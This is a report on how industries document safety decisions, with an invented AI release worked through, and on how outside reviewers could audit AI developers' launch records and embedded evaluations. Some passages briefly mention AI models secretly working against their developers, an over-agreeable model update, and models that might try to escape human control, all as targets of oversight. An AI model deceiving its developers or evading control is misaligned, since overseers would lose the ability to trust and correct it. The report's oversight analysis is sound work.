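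The estimated chance of an accident can matter even more than the factor. If the explosion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the company might have to spend £9.3 million. A manager who wanted to avoid an expensive measure would do better to dispute this estimate than the price, so a reader of the file needs to know who made the estimate and from what data.

The same test applies to the invented AI release, in which a three-week delay would cost $40 million and prevent about 1,200 harmful answers. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of those answers contributes to a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours launching on time. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to accept a delay costing up to $100 million, so it would have to wait.

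If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the limit would fall to $10 million and the company could apparently launch. But HSE also expects companies to allow for uncertainty. The cost would be four times the limit, and HSE would not find that margin convincing if the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Under the British approach, poor knowledge of a severe risk is a reason to spend more on safety.

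HSE would also question the $40 million. A company can count production it permanently loses, but if it will make the same sales later, it can count little more than the interest on the delayed income. The invented developer would have to distinguish customers who would wait three weeks from those who would leave for the rival. It also could not argue that it couldn't afford the delay, at least under the approach of the nuclear regulator, ONR, which ignores a company's ability to pay.

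Many British safety files contain no cost-benefit analysis. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) settles most cases by checking whether a company follows recognised good practice. A company can't rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to justify departing from good practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test to major chemical sites. A written comparison of costs and safety benefits is most useful where good practice doesn't exist yet, as with a new technology.

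#### Pressure to change the test

A 2011 judgment of Britain's Supreme Court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the law's wording, according to Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. Nail's law firm lobbied a government taskforce to replace the test with one of simple proportionality, and in November 2025 the taskforce recommended nearly the same wording.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, while maintaining protection for workers and the public. It argued that excessive caution had raised the cost of low-carbon power. If that is right, delay also carries a safety risk, since the alternative to a nuclear plant may be burning more fossil fuel. AI developers make a similar argument when they say that a pause would let less careful rivals take the lead. In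 both cases, the record should state the safety benefit of going ahead and provide evidence for it.

World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that the government expects to finish its reforms by the end of 2027. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) cites an assessment that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by September, and that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue.

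The US is moving in the same direction. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, in July 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its licensing and quality rules, and separately proposed dropping the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC's chairman wanted to remove "unnecessary conservatism". AI regulators who copy nuclear rules are therefore adopting rules that nuclear regulators consider partly excessive.

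### Whether safety management systems work

In *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007), Lynda Robson and colleagues searched eight databases and found 23 relevant articles. Only 13 were good enough to use, and the reviewers rated one of those as high quality. The results were mostly favourable and none showed harm, but the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to recommend for or against safety management systems.

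Matthew Thomas reached a slightly more positive conclusion in a 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Thomas found 37 directly relevant articles among about 2,000. Well-implemented systems seemed to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but there were few good studies. Thomas could not tell which parts of a system made the difference, so the review does not show that record-keeping itself prevents accidents.

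Studies of this kind are hard to interpret because careful companies are more likely to adopt a formal safety system. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) tried to separate this selection effect from the effect of certification itself at US workplaces that had gained a safety certificate. These workplaces already had fewer injuries than comparable ones before certification and improved further afterwards, so certification both reflected existing good practice and led to better practice.

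The evidence for inspections is stronger, because California's workplace regulator chose some of the sites it inspected at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% after an inspection, with no sign that the companies lost jobs or sales.

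All this research is better at measuring cuts and falls than explosions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a safety system halves a plant's annual chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Among 1,000 plants over ten years, researchers would expect an average of one disaster without the system and 0.5 with it. They could not reliably detect that difference, even though the system had halved the risk. For rare disasters, researchers rely on investigations of individual cases, which explain in detail how one organisation failed but don't show how many similar organisations avoided disaster.

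### Four disasters with the danger on file

#### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on a cold morning in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any previous flight. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers discussed the advice among themselves, overruled the engineers and sent NASA a signed page recommending launch.

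That page acknowledged that cold seals would be harder and slower to settle into place. But it presented the case for launching as an "engineering assessment" and left out that engineers still opposed launching. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the senior officials who approved the launch knew about neither the engineers' original written advice nor their continuing opposition. If the page had named the people who disagreed, those officials might have stopped the launch.

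The data discussed that evening were also misleading, because they came mainly from flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The commission added the flights without damage and found that seals had heat damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below.

Schedule pressure came partly from NASA's plan to increase to 24 flights a year. One NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April to launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to "accommodate a major customer". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to see seal damage as normal, through a series of reviews that followed the rules, and that managers did not knowingly gamble. If so, the earlier paperwork helped cause the problem, because each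 documented acceptance made the next one easier.

#### BP Texas City, 2005

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. BP had many warnings on file, including audits that described the refinery's condition as poor and a survey, completed weeks before the accident, in which some workers said they feared being killed there.

The Baker Panel, which examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries, reported in 2007 that BP's managers had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that the company was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Slips and strains happen often enough to count every month, but their number is a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. The panel also found that BP's audits focused on whether the required systems existed, and that the company sometimes failed to fix problems it had identified.

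The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that cost-cutting and production pressure had damaged safety at BP. After a merger in 1999, BP's executives told refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. In 2002 engineers proposed replacing an outdated venting system of the kind that released the fuel in the accident, but the company chose a cheaper option. A second inquiry, the Baker Panel, said it did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety for budgetary reasons. Investigators with wide access to a company can therefore find that it spent too little on safety without being able to show that anyone knowingly chose money over safety.

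#### The Nimrod safety case, 2006

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, should have found this danger when it prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer these figures at the meeting where it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. Most people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated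 the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

The defence ministry was trying to cut its logistics costs by 20%, and Haddon-Cave found that reorganisation and savings had distracted managers from checking that aircraft were fit to fly. This pressure was general and came before decisions about individual repairs. Nobody appears to have rejected a specific repair because of its price, so a search of the file for a decision that traded safety for money would have found nothing.

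Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written by the people who operate the equipment. British regulators are still working on this. In 2026 the government complained that nuclear companies had consultancies write overlong cases "to tick boxes for regulators". That June, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) replaced two guides with a simpler one to help turn safety cases back into practical documents that operators use, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

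#### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Delaware ruling on Boeing's directors depended on how little the board's papers covered safety, but engineers and managers lower in the company had written a great deal about it.

A committee of the US House of Representatives published many of these documents in its 2020 report on the aircraft. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The company mentioned the test in later internal documents but did not tell the FAA. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted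 workers were making mistakes and recommended halting production, but production continued.

Boeing had an unusually clear commercial motive. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the 737 MAX. Notes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function could increase the "certification and training impact". Boeing staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Together, the discount and the notes come close to a decision record showing that commercial reasons affected what a regulator would learn.

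After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated in an agency document that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Why audits and paperwork miss danger

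These four cases show that an organisation can produce a large safety file without learning much about its risks, and several researchers have tried to explain how. The cases don't show that records are useless, because nobody holds an inquiry when a warning works.

Andrew Rae and Drew Provan's *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019) distinguishes what people do in the name of safety from the conditions that keep workers from harm. A form, an audit or a meeting can satisfy a regulator, reassure managers or show commitment, and organisations may keep it for those reasons even if it prevents no accidents. *Probative blindness* (2017), by Rae and Rob Alexander, describes a more dangerous result, in which a safety activity makes people more confident without giving them any new information about the risk. The Nimrod safety case is an example, because the people who prepared it expected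 to find the aircraft safe and concluded that it was.

An AI developer can guard against this by writing down in advance which results would change its plans. OpenAI partly did so in its 2024 fallback plan for GPT-4o. A pass mark would have made the plan much stronger, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason not to be alarmed.

Audits have a related weakness. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae found that the corrective actions that followed safety audits mostly dealt with documents and administration, and seldom with serious physical hazards. An auditor can easily prove that a form is unsigned, but proving that a signed risk assessment is wrong takes more time and expertise, and the company may dispute it. Hutchinson and colleagues think audits can therefore reassure managers while leaving the main dangers untouched.

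Auditors may also write less when outsiders can read their reports. Industry groups told the trade magazine ISHN that inspectors' access to audits had led large companies to use vague language and limit how long they kept documents (*What if OSHA asks for your audits*).

 The groups wanted a law to limit that access, so they had reason to stress the harm, but the incentive they described is real.

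David Woods, an engineer who studies how organisations handle danger, explains why managers find it hard to slow down even when they take a warning seriously. In *Essential Characteristics of Resilience* (2006), he calls the choice to give up production to reduce a risk a sacrifice judgement. The lost production is immediate and easy to measure, but if the sacrifice works, no accident happens and colleagues may conclude that the delay was unnecessary. Managers who face this criticism a few times may wait for firmer evidence next time, which in a dangerous system may be an accident.

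So a company should expect to make some sacrifices that later look needless, and should protect the people who make them. An outsider could look for such sacrifices in the records. The two formal requests for delay that Zico Kolter described at OpenAI would be more informative alongside the later test results and management's reaction. A developer whose every delay turned out to be justified might have excellent judgement, or it might be stopping only when the danger is already obvious.

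### What AI developers could adopt

Applying several of these rules requires no special knowledge of AI. A developer could name the managers who may accept each level of risk, as airlines must, and give its testers a reporting line that bypasses the people responsible for the launch. OpenAI's advisory group would not clearly meet the nuclear standard of independence from cost and schedule, because company leaders appoint its members.

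The nuclear rules on serious problems would also have suited the Hugging Face tests. Plant staff must find the cause of a serious problem, document what they did about it and report both to management. They can also set hold points, where work stops until a designated person agrees to continue. A hold point after the July outage would have left a record of who approved the restart and why, though that person might still have approved it without understanding the danger.

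Management-of-change records would help with updates to existing models. The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o might have fallen outside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which exempts most minor updates. A chemical plant must review even a small process change unless it is a like-for-like replacement, and retraining a model on users' thumbs-up ratings is not one.

#### Known failures and stable technology

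The comparison is weaker where the older rules depend on experience. Engineers know many of the ways a pressure vessel can fail, and can use decades of experience to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems that deceive their users or help with a biological attack. The 1 in 1,000 chance in the worked example could be wrong by a factor of 100, and careful arithmetic would not correct it. The British approach is still useful here because it requires the company to write down its estimate and sets a presumption in favour of the safety measure when the estimate is poor.

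British companies also have a minimum standard that their competitors don't set. HSE lets a company relax a strict rule it adopted voluntarily, but only down to recognised good practice. AI has few agreed practices of this kind, so the marginal-risk clauses use a rival's safeguards as the baseline, however weak.

AI models also change faster than aircraft or reactors. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An inspection every three years would miss several generations of models. Periodic inspection would better suit aspects of a company that change less often, such as who can stop a launch and whether managers punish people who object.

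#### Inspectors and licences

Safety records in the older industries are useful partly because somebody outside the company can ask for them at any time. California's randomised inspections are evidence that inspections change behaviour, at least for ordinary injuries. The European AI Office is the closest thing AI has to an outside inspector, since it can demand documents without first suing. It would need staff who can judge whether a test was any good, and many people who can do that now work for the developers.

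Licensing gives a regulator more power still, because a nuclear operator must convince the regulator before it can start a reactor. Under SB 53, a developer does not need permission to release a model, and officials may first examine the decision after something has gone wrong. But a regulator can grant approval without important information. The FAA certified the 737 MAX for passenger service without knowing that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly in a simulator.

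## How an outside reviewer could check the records

An AI developer could withhold information from a reviewer, as Boeing did from the FAA, because the developer holds the records, knows which ones are embarrassing and usually sets the terms of the visit. Reviewers can partly overcome this by comparing the official record of a decision with material that staff produced for other reasons, such as calendars, sales forecasts and test logs.

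### Compliance and adequacy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could review whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review instead assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. In the invented release, a compliance reviewer would check that the advisory group met and that its advice reached the chief executive before the approval on 28 May. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether a 99% target was strict enough and whether launching at 96% was reasonable.

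A company can pass a compliance review and still keep poor records. OpenAI's frameworks don't require anyone to write down the cost of delay, so a reviewer could check every promise in them without learning that cost. But a compliance review is easier to start with, because the company has already published the standard and will find it harder to dispute the findings. Publishing the review could also help with marginal-risk decisions because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, it would give competitors evidence about one another's safety measures.

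They sort the evidence that a reviewer could use into four kinds:

- **Structural information** covers how the company intends to govern itself, such as its policies and organisation charts. In the invented case, it would show that an advisory group exists and whom it advises.
- **Procedural information** covers how the company puts those intentions into practice, and includes internal reports. The minutes containing the 4 to 1 vote would probably belong here.
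- **Operational information** covers how staff carry out the procedures. It comes from interviews and from inquiries outside the company. The head of safeguards could confirm having objected to the launch.
- **Technical information** covers the models and the systems around them. The test logs would confirm that the safeguards blocked 960 of 1,000 harmful requests.

A reviewer could compare this evidence directly with the wording of the framework, but vague wording makes that difficult. One solution is to translate the framework into controls, which are specific requirements that the company either meets or doesn't. Another is to translate it into processes and grade how mature each one is. For example, a reviewer could turn OpenAI's promise to document its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning into these controls:

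- For every model in scope, a document sets out the group's recommendation and reasons.
- The document is older than the release.
- The person who approved the release received the document before deciding.

Only the requirement for a document follows directly from OpenAI's wording. The other two requirements rest on one interpretation of the promise's purpose, and OpenAI might reject them, so it matters who writes the controls. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. The company must promptly send its directors each approved risk report, but a reviewer will struggle to prove a breach until someone sets a deadline.

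Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of a review, depending on how much a company is willing to do:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Standard | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A comprehensive set of controls |
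| If the company is not complying | No delay to its plans | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist reviewer would never see minutes or talk to staff, so this version of the review is almost useless for checking a particular decision. The more ambitious reviewer could find the 4 to 1 vote, but only the comprehensive one could check the 96% success rate against the logs. Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year, which matches the timing of the two stronger versions. Without a published review, outsiders can't tell which version Anthropic's resembles in its evidence and methods.

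### How much confidence an audit deserves

An auditor who has read the messages behind a decision deserves more trust than one who has read only the company's summary, even if both reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can usually vouch only for a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. Auditors at that level would see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.

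Auditors should get more access to governance records and staff interviews as the scope of the audit and the level of assurance increase. In the invented case, a level 1 auditor might accept the company's summary of the advisory group's advice, while a level 2 auditor might read the minutes and interview some of the members.

At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early trials to change that. For example, to rule out deception about the 1 June launch, auditors would have to establish that the company had handed over every relevant message and that nobody had altered any, even though the company runs the systems that store them. However many documents they read, they could still miss an important message on somebody's private phone.

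### The case for internal audit

An outsider who visits once a year learns about most decisions months after they are made. An internal audit team works at the company all year, so it could read the advisory group's recommendation in the week of a launch and notice if the minutes later described it differently.

Such a team should report to the board or one of its committees. If it reported to the chief executive, who is normally responsible for release decisions at OpenAI, it would be reviewing its own boss's decisions. Directors would also have a source of information besides management, which Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards lacked. For example, an internal auditor could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that a briefing had left out the advisory group's objection.

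Internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, so the public has little reason to trust their findings. But an outside reviewer could repeat some of their checks to see whether their work is reliable, then spend more time on the most disputed launches. Most of the developer frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 made no provision for internal auditors.

### Testing the record of a decision

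A reviewer checking the records of the invented release could start with the launch on 1 June and work backwards. The reviewer would use server logs to confirm that the model went live, then ask for the chief executive's approval, the advisory group's recommendation, the test report and the original test data, and check that they fit together. The company might have a test report and an approval but no evidence that the chief executive received the report.

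A reviewer who works forwards from the record may find that the company made good promises and forgot them. The head of safeguards was supposed to retest the model and report to the board committee by 30 June, so the reviewer would look for that report. The reviewer would also check the monitoring data to see whether the model stayed on sale after exceeding the limit of 500 harmful requests in a week. The company had forecast about 400 a week, close enough to the limit that someone should have been watching the count.

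Many important decisions don't end in a launch. When OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, and when it ran them without monitoring the agents' written reasoning, a reviewer had no release date to work backwards from. To find such decisions, a reviewer would need to look for events that someone must have approved or allowed, such as a change to a safeguard's settings, a shortened test plan or a security alert that staff closed without action. The reviewer could then ask who made each decision and where they recorded it, and treat the decision as unrecorded if nobody can answer.

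Minutes are an edited summary, so a reviewer needs to check them against messages and calendars from the same days. If the minutes describe a thorough discussion of the safeguards but the calendar shows a 15-minute meeting with nine agenda items, the discussion was probably short. Messages might show that the head of safeguards objected much more strongly than the minutes suggest. If the finance team forecast in early May that a three-week delay would cost $10 million, someone would need to explain why the memo to the chief executive put the cost at $40 million.

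The date typed on a memo proves little, but many document systems keep a history of changes, and mail servers log when messages arrive. These records can show whether a memo dated 28 May existed that day and how it changed later. A new paragraph of reasons added in September would suggest that someone was justifying the decision afterwards, but a spelling correction would not.

A company could make this test stronger by giving an outsider a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the decision. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The outsider would learn nothing about the contents from the code but could later confirm that the file had not changed. The code would not show whether the record was true when the company wrote it.

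People who lost an argument often know best what the file leaves out. The four advisory group members who voted to wait could say what evidence they presented and whether anyone mentioned the $40 million. The reviewer should ask the member who voted to launch the same questions, because dissenters can exaggerate too. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers. They are probably more likely to do so if the reviewer picks names from the attendance list, because then talking to the reviewer doesn't mark anyone as a critic.

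### How many decisions to check

Reviewers often check a random sample when there are too many records to read. Suppose a company makes many thousands of small decisions, such as minor updates to its models, and 5% of them lack a proper record. Each random check then has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 59 checks find at least one defective record is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

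A reviewer who checks 59 decisions and finds no defects can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are defective. The reviewer could still miss a serious problem. If 1% of the decisions lacked a proper record, 59 checks would have only about a 45% chance of finding one of them, and the reviewer would need 299 checks to raise the chance to 95%.

Sampling saves much less work when there are few decisions. Suppose the company made 40 major decisions in a year and two of them have defective records. If the reviewer reads *n* of the 40, the chance of missing both is:

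(40 − *n*)/40 × (39 − *n*)/39

If two of the 40 records are defective, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has a 5.8% chance of missing both. Reading 31 lowers that chance to 4.6%, so the reviewer must read at least 31 for a 95% chance of finding a defect. Reading all 40 makes more sense, particularly since a defective record among the last nine might belong to the most dangerous model.

These calculations also assume that the reviewer picks decisions at random from a complete list. If the list comes from the company's own file of decision records, every decision on it has a record, so checking it can't reveal a missing record. The reviewer should instead build the list from launches, alerts and system changes. Defects may not be random, because staff are probably most likely to skip the paperwork when a deadline is tight or an objection is embarrassing. For small decisions, the reviewer could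 examine the rushed and disputed ones first and then add a random sample that staff can't predict.

### What outside reviewers have examined so far

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In May 2026 METR published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. One problem was a survey about how Anthropic's models were being used. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

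METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was a useful check of a summary against the data behind it. According to the review, the reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But they were testing whether the argument supported its conclusion, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic's executives had relied on the flawed survey when they approved a release.

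METR's two reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. For its review of the section on automated research, METR saw extensive private data. It agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

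That finding is close to a compliance question because some of Anthropic's duties depend on which thresholds its models have crossed. A compliance reviewer would then ask who decided the models were below the threshold, what evidence that person had, and whether anyone disagreed.

METR gathered the private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider study of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR also saw figures on staff numbers and computing power. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish called some of the material commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development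 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic limited what METR could publish, but it was willing to show outsiders the kind of business information that a review of its decisions would need.

#### The report on four companies

METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what private information to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

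The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced both this rule and some of its later judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have been reasonable for a first attempt, but finding out which company keeps the worst records would require a reviewer with different priorities.

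#### METR staff inside Anthropic

Since October 2026, six METR employees have had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. McCandlish described the study of Anthropic's research speed, which had begun earlier, as separate from this programme.

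Outside assessors who work inside a developer, known as embedded evaluators, could in principle run many of the tests described above. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says one reason for the arrangement is that it wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making". However, a risk assessment team may never see board papers or sales forecasts, so evaluators with the same access as that team might miss the commercial half of the record.

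METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing three subjects: whether a developer's AI systems misbehave, whether they could cause serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up research. Management decisions are not among them, but they could still come up when METR investigates an incident, because METR wants to interview employees as well as examine what the models did.

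#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

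All four assignments are mainly about models and tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi complains that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI complies with its own safety practices and commitments.

Transluce may be the outside reviewer closest to being able to check these records. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can read the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, of how test results inform decisions to release models. That assessment could show how the safety evidence reached the decision-makers without showing what revenue or deadlines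 they weighed against it.

OpenAI's terms would also prevent some of the most useful tests. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, so they could not compare minutes with what staff wrote to one another. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no agreed standards for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

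#### The White House accord

Pressure for outside checks also comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI firms signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agrees to four layers of oversight: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks whether they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

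The internal team and the committee could together provide the internal audit function described above, as long as the team is independent of the managers who want to launch. The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This is narrower than a full review of decisions, because an auditor could confirm that all these systems work without examining why the company released a model.

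The accord also doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Still, the accord has had some effect, since OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under it.

| Outside review | Main evidence | Did it examine management decisions? |
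|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Private versions of the reports; for some reviews, further data and answers | No, mainly risk arguments |
| METR on four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and information about their use and monitoring | No, mainly models and safeguards |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | No, the pace of research |
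| METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Possible, but METR has published no such findings |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Selected models, data, tests and staff | Not in the first phase; Transluce may do so in part in 2027 |

No published review appears to have traced a release from the safety evidence and the commercial forecast to the person who approved it.

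### Whether outside review can work

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that a team as small as METR's can do the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and so to miss things.

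The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his concern. The three outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

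Reviewing major decisions is a much smaller job than reviewing the behaviour of thousands of agents. If a company makes 40 major decisions a year and one person needs five working days to check each, the work comes to 200 days, or less than one full-time job. The five days are a guess, and a disputed launch could take a month. But a small team could probably review every major decision if the company gave it that task and kept its files in order.

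The objection that reviewers depend on the company for access is harder to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and may not invite back a reviewer who causes trouble. Payment can add to the problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, but it still needs their permission to work inside them.

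Companies also have legitimate reasons to be careful about giving reviewers access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that companies can limit this risk by logging which files a reviewer opens and having the most sensitive ones read in a supervised room, which is better than withholding the files.

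Brundage and colleagues propose to protect auditors' independence with standard contract terms, waiting periods before auditors move to or from AI companies, and an official body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until such rules exist, reviewers can at least report what they asked for and didn't get. Transluce has promised to publish its requests for further access and OpenAI's answers. If OpenAI refused to show a reviewer the file on a particular launch, readers would learn more from that refusal than from the company's ordinary silence, though OpenAI might have a good security reason for refusing.

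Staff can also rehearse their answers or keep quiet. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to assessors. METR wants developers to allow private interviews, which would help. Detailed factual questions would help too, because a manager can easily prepare employees to say that safety comes first, but would find it much harder to prepare five people to give the same false account of a meeting when the reviewer has their calendars and messages.

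Reviewers may also cause companies to write better-looking records without making better decisions, as has happened with safety audits in other industries. Reviewers can best guard against this by relying on documents the company needs for its business. Managers can write a memo for the auditor that describes the launch date as flexible, but they can't easily tell their launch partners the same thing if they want those partners ready on 1 June. A company that falsified its sales forecasts to match its safety file would also mislead its own finance team.

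In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks talk of auditing is premature because AI companies make few standardised safety claims that anyone can clearly verify, and because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company had followed its procedure even though the procedure measured nothing useful.

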